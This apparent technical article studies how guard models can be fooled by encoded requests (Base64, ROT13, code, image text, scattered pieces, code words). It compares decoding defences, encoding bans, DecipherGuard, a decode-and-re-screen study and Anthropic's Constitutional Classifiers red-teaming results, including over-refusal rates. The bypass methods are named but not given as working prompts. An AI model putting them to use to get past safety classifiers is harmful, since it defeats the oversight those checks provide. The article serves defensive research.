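
ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying it twice restores the original. "Lunch" becomes "yhapu", then "lunch" again, so a program that applies ROT13 until the text stops changing will never finish. A programmer could still define a canonical form, such as whichever of the two versions comes first alphabetically. This rule would keep "lunch" but change "salad" to "fnynq", so the guard would have to check unreadable text.

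Repeated Base64 decoding eventually stops, since each pass shortens the text by about a quarter. But a program that decoded everything it could would damage ordinary English, because any word made of plain letters is valid Base64 if its length is a multiple of four. "Calendar", for example, has eight letters and decodes to six meaningless bytes. Setting a minimum length helps only partly, because some words are as long as "internationalisation", which has 20 letters.

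Keeping the original text is also useful even when the decoding is correct. If a programmer asks why a Base64 string is malformed, a model that receives only the decoded version can't answer.

### A limited set of views

The alternative is to leave the original text unchanged and produce several views of it for the guard. A program applies each decoder on its list to the original, then to the results, and so on up to a fixed depth. The gate blocks the request if the guard flags any view. Otherwise, the model receives the original.

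With d decoders and a depth of k, the largest possible number of views is

N = 1 + d + d² + … + dᵏ.

Suppose the list contains six decoders: Base64, hexadecimal, percent-encoding, ROT13, Morse code and reversed text. To depth three, that gives 1 + 6 + 36 + 216 = 259 views. If the guard wrongly flags a harmless view with probability p, and its errors are independent, the share of harmless requests it blocks is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1%, the results are:

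| Depth | Views, at most | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original only) | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 43 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 259 | 22.8% |
| 4 | 1,555 | 78.9% |

A guard that makes one mistake in a thousand views would thus block almost a quarter of harmless requests at depth three. To reduce that to 1%, it could make only about one mistake in 26,000 views.

Real errors aren't independent. The share of requests with at least one mistake could range from 0.1%, if the guard makes its mistakes on the same requests in every view, to 25.9% (259 times 0.1%), if no two mistakes fall on the same request. The independent case is therefore close to the worst one. But the guard's error rate may be higher than 0.1%, because many of the views are gibberish and guards can behave oddly on unusual text.

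The program doesn't need to produce most of the 259 views. A hexadecimal decoder can't decode an English sentence, and applying ROT13 twice returns text that the guard has already checked. The program can also skip the guard for a view that isn't readable in any language, though it should still try the other decoders on that view, because it may contain a second layer of encoding. If five views of a typical harmless message reach the guard, the share of harmless messages flagged falls to 0.5%.

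Attackers don't send typical messages, so the program also needs firm limits:

- **Depth.** Few harmless messages have more than two or three layers of encoding.
- **Size.** Base64 decoding makes a text smaller, but decompression can turn a tiny file into gigabytes. The program should count the decoded bytes as they arrive and not trust the size that the file declares.
- **Time.** If a guard takes 50 milliseconds per view, 259 views take 13 seconds one after another.

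A program that reaches a limit should hold or refuse the message. If it lets the message through, an attacker can get past the check by adding one more layer than the limit allows. Approving an oversized text after reading only the first part is equally unsafe.

The order of the decoders matters as well. OpenAI's *Contains PII* documents a check for personal data, such as phone numbers, in the company's Guardrails library. The check can optionally look inside Base64, hexadecimal and URL-encoded strings. Hexadecimal uses only the digits and the letters a to f, all of which Base64 uses too, so a program that tries Base64 first can turn a hexadecimal string into nonsense and miss the phone number inside. Web addresses often write the equals sign at the end of a Base64 string as a percent code, which the program has to undo before it decodes the Base64. But if someone put a URL-encoded web address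 inside a Base64 string, the program has to decode the Base64 first. No fixed sequence handles every case, which is the main argument for using a tree of views that includes every sequence, despite the extra computation.

Even a full tree contains only the encodings its designers listed, so a model that can decode some other encoding can still read a request that the guard cannot.

### The rule against decoding twice

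A guard that decodes three layers deep appears to conflict with MITRE's *CWE-174*, which warns against decoding the same input twice. Microsoft fixed the best-known case of that flaw, in its web server IIS, in May 2001 (Microsoft, 2001). Web addresses can't contain spaces, so browsers write a space as %20 and the server converts it back. The percent sign has its own code, %25. If a visitor asked for "lunch%2520menu", the server first decoded the name to "lunch%20menu" and ran its security checks on that. Then, because of a programming error, it decoded the name again and opened "lunch menu".

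This does no harm with a lunch menu, but the checks existed to keep visitors inside the website's own folders, and a doubly encoded name could pass them and still lead outside. CERT Coordination Center's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) explains that IIS checked names after decoding them, as security engineers recommend, but then needlessly decoded them again. An attacker could run the server's own commands with the rights of an anonymous visitor's account, which by default were enough to change web pages or reformat the drive. Microsoft's patch moved the checks to after the last decoding.

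IIS was unsafe because the server used a name it had never checked, not because of how many times it decoded the name. A guard may decode a message ten times to produce views, as long as the model or tool behind it doesn't decode the message an eleventh time. The limit of one decoding is still right for software that has to act on a single result, because a second decoding can also change a percent code that the writer wanted to keep. If a file is really called "lunch%20menu", the software would look for "lunch menu" and not find it.

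Programmers still make this mistake. In August 2026, NIST's *CVE-2026-75899 Detail* described it in fast-uri, a software library that parses web addresses. The library decoded the destination computer's name once while reading the address and again while reassembling it. As a result, an address that seemed to lead elsewhere could point to the machine making the request, where services often trust requests from the same machine. Docker's *CVE-2026-75899* adds that an earlier security fix had introduced the second decoding.

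A flaw that GCVE published in October 2026 is closer to the mistake in an AI pipeline. Hono, a framework for building websites, checked certain malformed addresses against its access rules in their encoded form, but the component that served the files decoded them further, so visitors could reach files without going through the login check. A guard and a model can likewise interpret the same text differently.

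### Refusing encoded text

Docker's page suggests that people who cannot yet install the repaired version of fast-uri reject any address whose host name contains an encoded percent sign. This is a good rule because it is short, exact and unlikely to block legitimate addresses, whose host names have no reason to contain one.

Amazon describes a similar ban for AI applications that use Bedrock Guardrails, its service for screening what goes into and comes out of a model. AWS News Feed's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* summarises three layers of defence, the last being "zero-tolerance" detection of encodings. The ban uses the service's *denied topics*, which block prompts and answers that match a company's description of an unwanted topic. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a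 bank that doesn't want its assistant to discuss cryptocurrencies.

A ban avoids most of the problems with views. The program doesn't have to work out how many layers a message has, or in which order to remove them, because it can refuse the message as soon as it detects the outermost layer. It also doesn't have to search a tree or risk filling the memory with a decompressed file.

AWS offers two denied topics for tag characters as an alternative to its filter. A denied topic is a description with a few sample phrases, which is an imprecise way to specify a character range. All five sample phrases for the second topic fall outside the range in its own definition. They stand for characters between U+E0120 and U+E017F, which are *variation selectors*, invisible characters that choose between different forms of the character before them. Some people need these to write a Chinese or Japanese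 name correctly. AWS advises companies to test the topics for false alarms on their expected traffic. It also points out that a denied topic can only block or detect a message, not clean it, so an entire message might be refused because it includes a Welsh flag.

A ban on all encodings affects many more people. Programmers paste configuration files, certificates and error logs that contain Base64 or hexadecimal. Security analysts need help with suspicious messages because the messages are encoded. Radio amateurs practise Morse code, and children learning about ciphers often start with ones like ROT13. Banning percent-encoding would be especially unfair, because a copied link to an Arabic or Hindi page often consists mostly of percent codes, while a link to an English page may have none. A strict ban applied to the raw email in the office example would reject the caterer's quote, because attachments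 are sent in Base64.

How much this matters depends on the application. Customers of a bank's assistant rarely need to send it Base64, and rephrasing a refused request in plain words takes them a few seconds. A coding assistant with the same rule would be unable to do some of its tasks. The ban also depends on how accurately the system detects encoded text. Long Base64 strings are easy to recognise, but ROT13 consists of ordinary letters and spaces, so the detector has to test whether the words resemble a language, and the system will sometimes refuse a list of surnames or a sentence in Welsh.

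A company can combine these approaches. It can first delete tag characters, except in the three flags that need them, because they have almost no other use. It can then decode the common formats to a depth of two and have a guard check the results, which are at most 43 views of the text with six decoders. Finally, it can refuse only text that is still encoded. Programmers can still get help with a Base64 certificate, and the refusals mainly affect people who have wrapped a message in three layers of encoding, few of whom have an innocent reason to do so.

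## Two tests of decoding a request before screening it

Developers can quickly decode a few common formats with free software before a guard reads a request. Two research teams have measured how many attacks this stops. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave a guard three fixed decoders and some extra training, and it then blocked 94% of disguised harmful prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to do the decoding, and counted an attack as successful if any of eleven encodings got the harmful request answered. Even with the guard that did best in their main experiment, attackers succeeded on 43% of requests. The two results are closer than they look because the teams counted success differently.

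### Three decoders and a retrained guard

Yang and colleagues worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant was receiving more and more malicious prompts. They built on Llama Guard 3, a guard from Meta that reads a prompt and answers "safe" or "unsafe". It blocked 82% of harmful prompts in plain language but only 57% of the same prompts in disguise. DecipherGuard handles a prompt in four steps:

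1. It tries to decode the prompt as Base64.
2. If that fails, a language detector checks for one particular language that guards tend to know poorly. If the prompt is in that language, Google's translation service turns it into English.
3. Otherwise, the program tries every possible shift of the alphabet and keeps the version that looks most like English. An ordinary English prompt comes through unchanged.
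4. The guard reads the result.

The program stops at the first decoder that applies, so it removes only one layer of encoding. It also replaces the original text with the decoded version, so the guard never receives the original.

Llama Guard 3 misses 18% of harmful prompts in plain language, and even perfect decoding would not change that. Decoding also would not help with disguises that use ordinary English, such as a fictional scenario. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the guard further with *low-rank adaptation*, which keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a small correction. For a weight matrix W, the corrected matrix is W + AB. When W is a square matrix of the guard's main width, 4,096 × 4,096, A is 4,096 × 8 and B is 8 × 4,096. Together, A and B hold 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in W. Training took 58 minutes on two graphics cards.

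Yang and colleagues took 1,879 harmful prompts from four public collections and disguised each one in ten ways, using five misleading templates, three encodings and two programming tasks. Of the resulting 18,790 attack prompts, they used 940 for training and 15,032 for testing. They split the attack prompts at random, so the same harmful prompt could appear in training in one disguise and in testing in another. All ten disguises appeared in both sets.

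On this test, DecipherGuard blocked 94.05% of attacks, while three existing guards blocked between 28.67% and 57.48%. The improvement was largest for the encodings that the program can undo. The block rate rose from 3% with plain Llama Guard 3 to 99% with DecipherGuard for Base64, from 5% to 85% for shifted alphabets, and from 33% to 76% for translated prompts.

### What the decoders added

Yang and colleagues also tested 2,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions for training language models. They combined the two results into a single score,

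score = √(D × (1 − F)),

where D is the share of attacks blocked and F is the share of harmless prompts blocked. A guard that blocks everything scores zero, as does one that blocks nothing. Because the paper gives D and the score for each version of the system, we can solve for F:

| Version | Attacks blocked | Combined score | Harmless prompts blocked (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.65% | 75.88% | 0.1% |
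| With the decoders | 76.23% | 87.26% | 0.1% |
| With the extra training | 92.31% | 95.64% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 96.44% | 1.1% |

The full system blocked about 22 of the 2,000 harmless prompts, or about 1%, which is a good result. The score of 96.44% is a poor guide, though, because a guard that stopped every attack and blocked 7% of harmless prompts would get the same score. A toll-road company would care a great deal whether its assistant turned away 7% of customers or 1%.

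The table also shows that most of the gain came from training. The decoders added almost 19 points to the untrained guard but less than 2 points to the trained one. One possible reason is that the trained guard had learned to treat encoded text as suspicious. Every training example was an attack labeled "unsafe", so the guard never saw harmless encoded text in training. Yang and colleagues also encoded only the harmful prompts in the test, so it could not reveal such a habit. We therefore don't know how much of the 94% came from understanding the requests.

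If the trained guard does treat encoded text as suspicious, the decoders may help honest users more than security. A programmer's harmless Base64 string would reach the guard as plain English and probably pass.

The decoders added little time, raising the typical time per prompt from 333 to about 371 milliseconds. Nearly all of the increase came from trying the alphabet shifts. The half millisecond reported for translation is a median over all prompts, few of which needed translating, so it is a poor estimate of how long a user would wait for a translation.

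### Letting the model decode for its guard

Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed decoders with the *target model*, the model that will eventually answer the request. Their targets were vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and the defence has three steps:

1. Recover the image text. The target model transcribes all the text in the image and adds a sentence describing the rest of the picture.
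2. Decode the request. The target model restates what the user is asking for in one or two sentences of plain English, with instructions not to answer it. The guard reads this restatement.
3. Re-screen the text as it stood before decoding. The guard also reads the user's typed text together with the transcript.

Let t be the typed text and ρ the transcript. The guard G then checks two views,

r = t + ρ and d = decode(r),

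and the gate blocks the request if G flags either of them. If both pass, the target model answers the original input.

When a request contains no image, r is exactly what the guard would have read without the defence, so re-screening only restores the input that decoding replaced. When the request is in an image, r contains text that a text-only guard could not have read.

Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and encoded each in eleven ways. Five were text: two kinds of formal notation, a classical language, Base64 and computer code. The other six were images, with the lettering plain, faint, partly covered or scattered among other text. The harmless prompts, 300 as text and 300 as images, came from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of acceptable questions that look harmful. They were spread evenly over ten subjects.

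These prompts were sent to two target models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, each paired with five guards in turn. Four of the guards read only text, and GuardReasoner-VL also reads images. Each pair was tested with the guard alone, with recovery and decoding added, and with re-screening added as well, which made 30 configurations. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, so getting past the guard wasn't enough for an attack to count as a success.

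### Counting an attacker's best attempt

Most studies of such defences report the average success rate of the attacks. An attacker doesn't have to use an average attack, however, and can try another encoding if one fails. The *best-of-suite rate* allows for this. Let B be the set of harmful requests and A the set of attacks, and let s_a(b) be 1 if attack a gets a harmful answer to request b and 0 if it doesn't. Then

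best-of-suite rate = (1/|B|) Σ_{b∈B} max_{a∈A} s_a(b).

The maximum is 1 if at least one attack works on that request. Zhang and colleagues took the idea from AutoAttack, a standard test of image classifiers.

Suppose there are ten requests and five attacks, and each attack works on two requests. The average success rate is 20%, regardless of which requests each attack works on. If all five attacks work on the same two requests, the best-of-suite rate is also 20%. If no two attacks work on the same request, the attacker can get an answer to all ten, and the best-of-suite rate is 100%.

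In the experiment, the attacks mostly succeeded on different requests. With the guard WildGuard in front of Qwen2.5-VL, the average attack succeeded 19% of the time and the strongest 45% of the time, but at least one attack succeeded on 77% of the requests (the best-of-suite rate). Across the five guards on that model, the best-of-suite rate was about four times the average attack's success rate. Adding decoding raised this ratio, to almost seven for one guard, because decoding weakened most attacks but a few still worked.

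The two measures can move in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues also tested SemanticSmooth, a published defence that paraphrases a request several times, answers each version and takes a majority vote. Doubling the number of paraphrases from five to ten lowered the average success rate from 23.5% to 22.0% but raised the best-of-suite rate from 81% to 83%. That rise is within the noise, but someone looking only at the average would have thought the defence had improved.

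The stricter measure assumes that the attacker can make eleven attempts at each request. That is realistic for an anonymous chatbot and less so for a service that suspends accounts after a few blocked requests. Adding an attack to the suite can raise the rate but cannot lower it, so rates from studies with different suites are hard to compare.

### A new view or a reworded one

Transcribing an image lets a text-only guard read content it could not read before, whereas restating a transcript gives it another version of text it can already read. Both steps change the block rate, and Zhang and colleagues separated their effects by counting the guard's own decisions.

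Before recovery, the text-only guards blocked none of the image attacks, except with one encoding that leaves a key phrase in the typed text. After recovery, they blocked 67–90%, although the scattered text remained harder to catch. As the title *Blind, Not Weak* suggests, the guards had missed requests they could recognise because they never received the text.

A guard that reads images blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The two text-only guards in that paper likewise never received the images. On Pixtral 12B, a model that readily answers such requests, the image-reading guard cut attack success from 60% to 2%, while the text-only guards left it at 59% and 61%. A developer can therefore close this gap without transcribing anything by choosing a guard that reads images, if that guard is accurate enough. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GuardReasoner-VL on its own blocked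 only 69% of image attacks on Qwen2.5-VL, and it also blocked 48% of the harmless images.

To find out what rewording does, Zhang and colleagues gave the guards four versions of the same image requests. These are the results for WildGuard on Qwen2.5-VL:

| What the guard reads | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The typed text only | 9% | 0% |
| The exact transcript | 92% | 69% |
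| The transcript, reworded but not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| The decoded request | 69% | 48% |

The exact transcript was by far the best view for catching attacks. Rewording it more than halved the block rate, and decoding recovered only about half of the loss. Missing words explain much of this. The transcript kept 80% of the important words in the original request, the decoded version 40% and the reworded version 25%. A short restatement sometimes omits what made the request harmful.

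Transcribing the text in images also led the guards to block more harmless images, because harmless text is transcribed too. Llama Guard 3 blocked 70 points more of the attacks and 9 points more of the harmless images, while Qwen3Guard blocked 80 points more of the attacks and 70 points more of the harmless images. The transcripts were produced in the same way, so the difference comes mostly from how each guard classifies borderline questions.

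Changing the wording of the instructions gave a worse trade-off. One alternative wording raised WildGuard's block rate by 13 points for attacks and 23 points for harmless prompts. Another slightly lowered the block rate for attacks and raised it by 13 points for harmless prompts. A developer who looked only at attacks might adopt the first wording because it seems to improve decoding, when it mainly makes the guard stricter.

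A text-only guard is blind to image attacks because it never receives the image, but it does receive every character of a Base64 string or a logical formula. To examine what guards do with such text, *Unread or Unenforced?* trained a simple classifier on a guard's internal activity for plain requests, then applied it to encoded ones. In some cases the classifier detected harmful content in the guard's activity even though the guard labeled the request safe. More training on verdicts could fix that kind of error, but it can't help when the guard never recovers the text's meaning. In those cases, a decoder has to supply the meaning.

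### What the full defence achieved

The next table gives the best-of-suite rates and over-refusal for Qwen2.5-VL. Over-refusal includes requests that the target model refused by itself.

| Guard | Attack success: alone | With decoding | With re-screening | Over-refusal: alone | With decoding | With re-screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | – | – | 26% | – | – |
| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 43% | 48% | 62% | 83% |
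| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 50% | 49% | 62% | 83% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 63% | 65% | 59% | 85% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 58% | 44% | 47% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 49% | 29% | 33% | 36% |

Decoding helped some guards and harmed others. Re-screening lowered attack success for every guard, and did so again on InternVL3, from 94% with no defence to between 49% and 69%. After Zhang and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, the benefit of re-screening remained statistically significant in eight of the ten pairs of guard and model, while the benefit of decoding remained significant in none. Results were much the same on a second set of 100 harmful requests that had not been used to design the defence.

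Re-screening also raised over-refusal in all ten pairs. Over-refusal rates for WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and GuardReasoner-VL rose to 83–85% on Qwen2.5-VL and 89–91% on InternVL3. A restatement tends to soften the alarming phrasing of a harmless question, and re-screening shows the guard the original phrasing again. On text prompts, decoding had lowered WildGuard's over-refusal from 79% to 68%.

None of the 30 configurations reduced attack success to 40% or less while keeping over-refusal under 70%. These limits are generous to the defence but somewhat arbitrary, because Zhang and colleagues chose the 40% limit to describe the gap they had found. If both limits were 50%, Llama Guard 3 with re-screening would pass on Qwen2.5-VL. InternVL3 was unlikely to pass any such test, because it refused 60% of the harmless prompts even without a guard.

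Llama Guard 3 offers the best trade-off between attack success and over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-VL, the full defence with Llama Guard 3 reduced attack success by 17 points compared with the guard alone, and increased over-refusal by about 7 points. With WildGuard, the reduction was twice as large, but over-refusal rose by 35 points. For a service with many honest users, Llama Guard 3 is the more sensible of the two, even though about half of attacks would still succeed.

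### Why decoding made Llama Guard 3 worse

Decoding raised the best-of-suite rate for Llama Guard 3 from 66% to 78%. Of the 100 harmful requests, 5 became safe and 17 became vulnerable. The computer-code encoding caused almost all of the increase.

Most guards handle harmful requests in code badly. On average, the five guards blocked 97% of the requests in plain language but only 43% of the same requests in code. Llama Guard 3 was the exception, blocking 94% in both forms. When Qwen2.5-VL restated the requests in code, it tended to describe the programming task and omit the harmful content. Llama Guard 3 blocked only 21% of the requests when it screened these harmless descriptions. The target model still received the original code and produced the harmful answer, so the success rate of this one attack rose from 2% to 49%.

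The guard had checked T(x) while the model used x, and for code the two differed.

Re-screening undid most of the damage because Llama Guard 3 could read the code again. The best-of-suite rate fell from 78% to 49%, well below the 66% for the guard alone, because the guard now also had the transcripts of the images. Decoding had weakened WildGuard much less, since it blocked only 28% of the raw code and 27% of the decoded requests.

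Llama Guard 3's 94% is also somewhat suspect, because it blocked 10% of harmless requests in plain language but 61% of the same requests written as code. It still distinguishes harmful code from harmless code, but part of its score comes from blocking the code format itself. The over-refusal figures don't include these extra refusals, because the harmless prompts in the main test were not written as code, so a coding assistant with this guard could refuse far more harmless requests than the table suggests.

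The code encoding also affects the study's main statistical result. With it removed from the suite, the benefit of decoding becomes significant in nine of ten pairs, and the benefit of re-screening in only two. Attackers can still use the code encoding, so the original result is the right one for judging the whole defence. But a developer who can handle code separately has more reason to use decoding than that result suggests.

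### Ways around the trade-off

A milder rule might block a request only if the guard flags both views. This can't stop more attacks than decoding alone, which would also block every request the milder rule blocks. In a separate run with WildGuard, attack success was 76% under the milder rule, 61% with decoding alone and 38% when a flag on either view was enough to block a request. The milder rule still refused 57% of harmless prompts.

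Adjusting how readily a guard blocks didn't help much either. Four of the five guards could keep over-refusal at or below 35% only by blocking nothing. A decoder ten times larger restated scattered image text better, but attacks through text succeeded more often and over-refusal rose by 3 or 4 points.

Combining the defence with SemanticSmooth worked better. SemanticSmooth alone left a best-of-suite rate of 81%, but it nearly eliminated the code attack, because a paraphrase of a program no longer works as a program. It did little against images, which it passes on unchanged, but recovery handles those well. Running WildGuard and re-screening before SemanticSmooth cut the best-of-suite rate to 30%, the lowest in the study. Over-refusal was 84%, about the same as without SemanticSmooth. The result is promising but not established, because it comes from one guard and one target model.

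Without re-screening, recovery and decoding required 2.2 times as many calls to the target model as a guard alone and took 1.9 times as long. Re-screening added a second call to the guard but none to the target model, which brought the time to 2.2 times that of the guard alone. SemanticSmooth then answers each surviving request five times and makes ten further calls to other models. By comparison, DecipherGuard's fixed decoders add about 11% to the guard's running time.

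An attacker who knows about the decoder may look for a request whose short restatement sounds harmless but whose full version is harmful. Zhang and colleagues tested this with an automated attacker that could revise each request up to eight times after seeing the system's response. Its success rate against decoding was 38%, compared with 7% for a single attempt without feedback. Re-screening reduced the 38% to 25%. The attacker got an answer much more often than that, but many of the answers were useless to it because it had removed the harmful part of the request to pass the guard.

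### How far the figures carry

The 83% over-refusal rate was measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions selected for looking harmful, so it doesn't mean that the defence would refuse 83% of ordinary requests. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is much more likely to be refused than someone who asks for a recipe, and most people ask for things like recipes. The figures are useful for comparing guards, and they matter to nurses, security researchers and others whose work involves questions that look harmful. Estimating how often a guard would refuse ordinary users requires refusal rates on real traffic, which Anthropic has published for its classifiers.

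The target models are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and often decoded poorly. Qwen2.5-VL's restatement preserved the original request in 42% of cases and InternVL3's in 51%. Neither could restate a Base64 request correctly, but this did little harm here because the models couldn't follow Base64 requests either, so the attack almost never worked. A larger model can read more encodings, which gives attackers more ways to disguise a request but also lets the model decode more requests for its guard to check. The experiment with the larger decoder doesn't show which effect is larger, because the model answering the requests stayed small.

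All five guards checked only the model's input. A guard on the output could catch a harmful answer after a disguised request got through, and for the code encoding that might be easier than recognising the request. Adding such a guard could lower the attack success rates considerably, though it would also add refusals.

Some attacks were also weaker than they could have been, because the model that translated requests into the classical language refused to translate 26 of the 100, and these counted as failed attacks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this lowers the best-of-suite rates by at most 6 points. Rates for a single configuration also changed by as much as 10 points when the team repeated the experiment, so the ranking of guards with similar results is unreliable.

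### DecipherGuard under the stricter measure

Yang and colleagues report an average over ten disguises, which gives a miss rate of 6%. Their weakest reported result for an encoding was for translated prompts, where the guard caught 76.33% and missed about 24%. An attacker who could try all ten disguises would succeed at least that often. This stricter measure therefore makes the attacker look at least four times as successful as the average does, much as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

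The attacker's success rate would be highest if no two disguises worked on the same request. It would then be the sum of the ten miss rates, or about 60%. If the misses were independent, it would be just under half. The true figure is probably between 24% and 60%, but the paper doesn't give the per-request results needed to calculate it. These figures cover every request that passes the guard, including some that the model behind it would refuse or misunderstand. Zhang and colleagues counted only harmful answers, so DecipherGuard's 24% can't be compared directly with their 43%.

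DecipherGuard would probably do worse against the eleven encodings. Its fixed decoders can undo only one of them, Base64, and it cannot read images. The extra training might help with code, since two of the ten disguises in training used programming tasks, but nobody has tested whether it carries over to formal notation or a classical language. DecipherGuard is a reasonable, low-overhead defence against the disguises it was built for, but 94% is too optimistic an estimate of how it would do against an attacker who can choose others.

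A fair test would encode the 2,000 harmless prompts in the same ways as the harmful ones and count how many the guard blocks. It would also give the guard the original prompt alongside the decoded one. For Base64, the original should add little because the decoding is exact. For translation, the original might help the guard catch some of the 24% that now get through, if the guard recognises anything in it that the English version lost.

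## Anthropic's classifiers: judging an answer together with its question

Unlike the guards in those two tests, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check the answer as well as the request. They cover only requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the first version, from January 2025, separate classifiers checked the request and the answer. A year later, Anthropic described a successor that checks the two together because testers had found ways to make a harmful answer look harmless when judged without the request.

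### Training examples from a list of rules

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted subjects in plain English. The list for chemical weapons forbids help with making or obtaining restricted chemicals, for instance, and permits school chemistry and the chemistry of cooking. The team turned such a list into classifiers as follows:

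1. A language model that had learned to help with any request wrote questions on each subject, and answers to them.
2. Other software varied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known attack techniques.
3. The classifiers learned from the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

DecipherGuard's extra training was similar, but all its examples were attacks. Sharma and colleagues also varied harmless examples, so a disguise alone was weaker evidence of harm. But their input classifier learned to block any attempt to set up coded communication with the model, whatever the code was for. This is close to Amazon's ban on encodings and has the same drawback for people who enjoy ciphers.

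After each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

### People who tried to break the first version

Anthropic paid outsiders to attack, or red-team, a prototype in search of a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject. The 183 active participants were given ten forbidden questions and offered a top prize of $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks. None of the 113 reports they submitted described a method that got all ten questions answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

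The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so this result is weak evidence of how a usable product would perform. Sharma and colleagues then built a milder version for chemical weapons only. On 10,000 machine-generated attacks, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The rise in refusals was about 19 in 5,000 conversations, which is not statistically significant.

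In February 2025 the public had a week to attack a guarded model. According to Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, 339 people got past at least the first of eight questions, spending roughly 3,700 hours in total. Four got past all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful methods included using encodings that got past the output classifier, role-playing, and replacing chemical names with harmless words. Training on disguised examples had therefore narrowed the decode gap but not closed it.

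### One answer, two questions

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses of the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long, harmless text, such as a program, and have the model put them together. The input classifier often missed these pieces. Attackers could also have the model answer in code words. In one case, the model called chemical reagents "food flavorings", so the text sent to the output classifier looked like cooking advice.

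A better output classifier can't fully solve the second problem, because it receives only the answer and classifies it the same way whatever the question was. If the same text is real cooking advice after one question and an encoded chemical procedure after another, the classifier must be wrong in one of the two cases. The attacker can decode the answer using the key in the question, which the classifier doesn't receive.

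An *exchange classifier* computes g(q, y). It first reads the question alone, as an input classifier would, and then rereads the conversation as the answer grows. This also helps with questions scattered in pieces, because the model often reassembles them in its answer. The result tends to resemble the ciphers that the classifier has learned to block. Cunningham and colleagues gave their existing input classifier the answer as well, which required no new training method.

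These attacks make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of them on graduate-level science questions, where Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%. It scored 32% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two is worrying because it suggests that a patient attacker could find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

### A cheap check before a costly one

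The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because a larger model had to read the answers. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute with a *cascade*. A first stage that needs little compute reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate second stage, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage only leads to another check, so that stage can raise many without annoying users.

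If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share r of the traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

c = c₁ + r·c₂.

In the first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and r was about 10%, so the average compute was 0.43 c₂. The first stage accounted for 77% of that, so the obvious next step was to reduce the compute it used.

The final system does this with a *linear probe*, a small classifier that works on the numbers Claude computes internally while it reads and writes. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up, which takes almost no extra compute because Claude has already computed the numbers. In training, the team averaged the result over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not get a whole answer flagged. With c₁ close to zero and r at 5.5%, the average compute falls to 0.055 c₂, about an eighth of the earlier figure.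 For suspicious exchanges, the system combines both scores, z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier, and blocks the exchange if z is too high.

A probe also has an advantage against encodings that only the model can read, because it works on the model's internal representation of the text. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its output. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it separately. It does show that the probe and the external classifier tend to make different mistakes, which is a good reason to combine them.

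In any cascade, the second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage doesn't send to it. If the first stage sends on 95% of attacks, the system will catch at most 95%, however good the second stage is.

### Results of the 2026 tests

Red-teamers attacked each design with eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

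| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per million attempts | Production queries refused | Running cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

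The clearest result is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the rate of the 2025 design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none if attempts are independent. Together, the three designs that read the whole exchange had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the separate classifiers. The combined result is better evidence for judging question and answer together than for any particular version of that approach. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the prizes and half of the questions changed between campaigns. Red-teamers in the later campaigns also received sample questions with the marking scheme, which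 should have made their work easier.

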